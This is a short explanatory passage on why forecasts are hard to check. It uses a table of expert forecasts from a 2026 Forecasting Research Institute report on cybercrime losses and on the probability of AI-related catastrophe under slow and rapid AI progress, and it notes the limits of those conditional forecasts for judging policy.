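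A near date doesn't by itself make a forecast easy to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what LEAP's experts expected if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030:

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
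| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

(A catastrophe here kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.)

The FBI's figures will show how accurate the cybercrime forecasts were for whichever scenario comes closer to what happens. The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 can be checked at about the same time, but if no catastrophe occurs, officials will learn almost nothing about whether 0.08% or 1% was the better estimate.

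In the last row, the experts put the risk at 10% if AI happens to progress rapidly and 2% if it happens to progress slowly. A government can't take the difference as a forecast of how much a law slowing AI down would reduce the risk. If progress is slow because the technology is difficult, it will be slow everywhere, whereas developers in other countries could ignore a law and continue.
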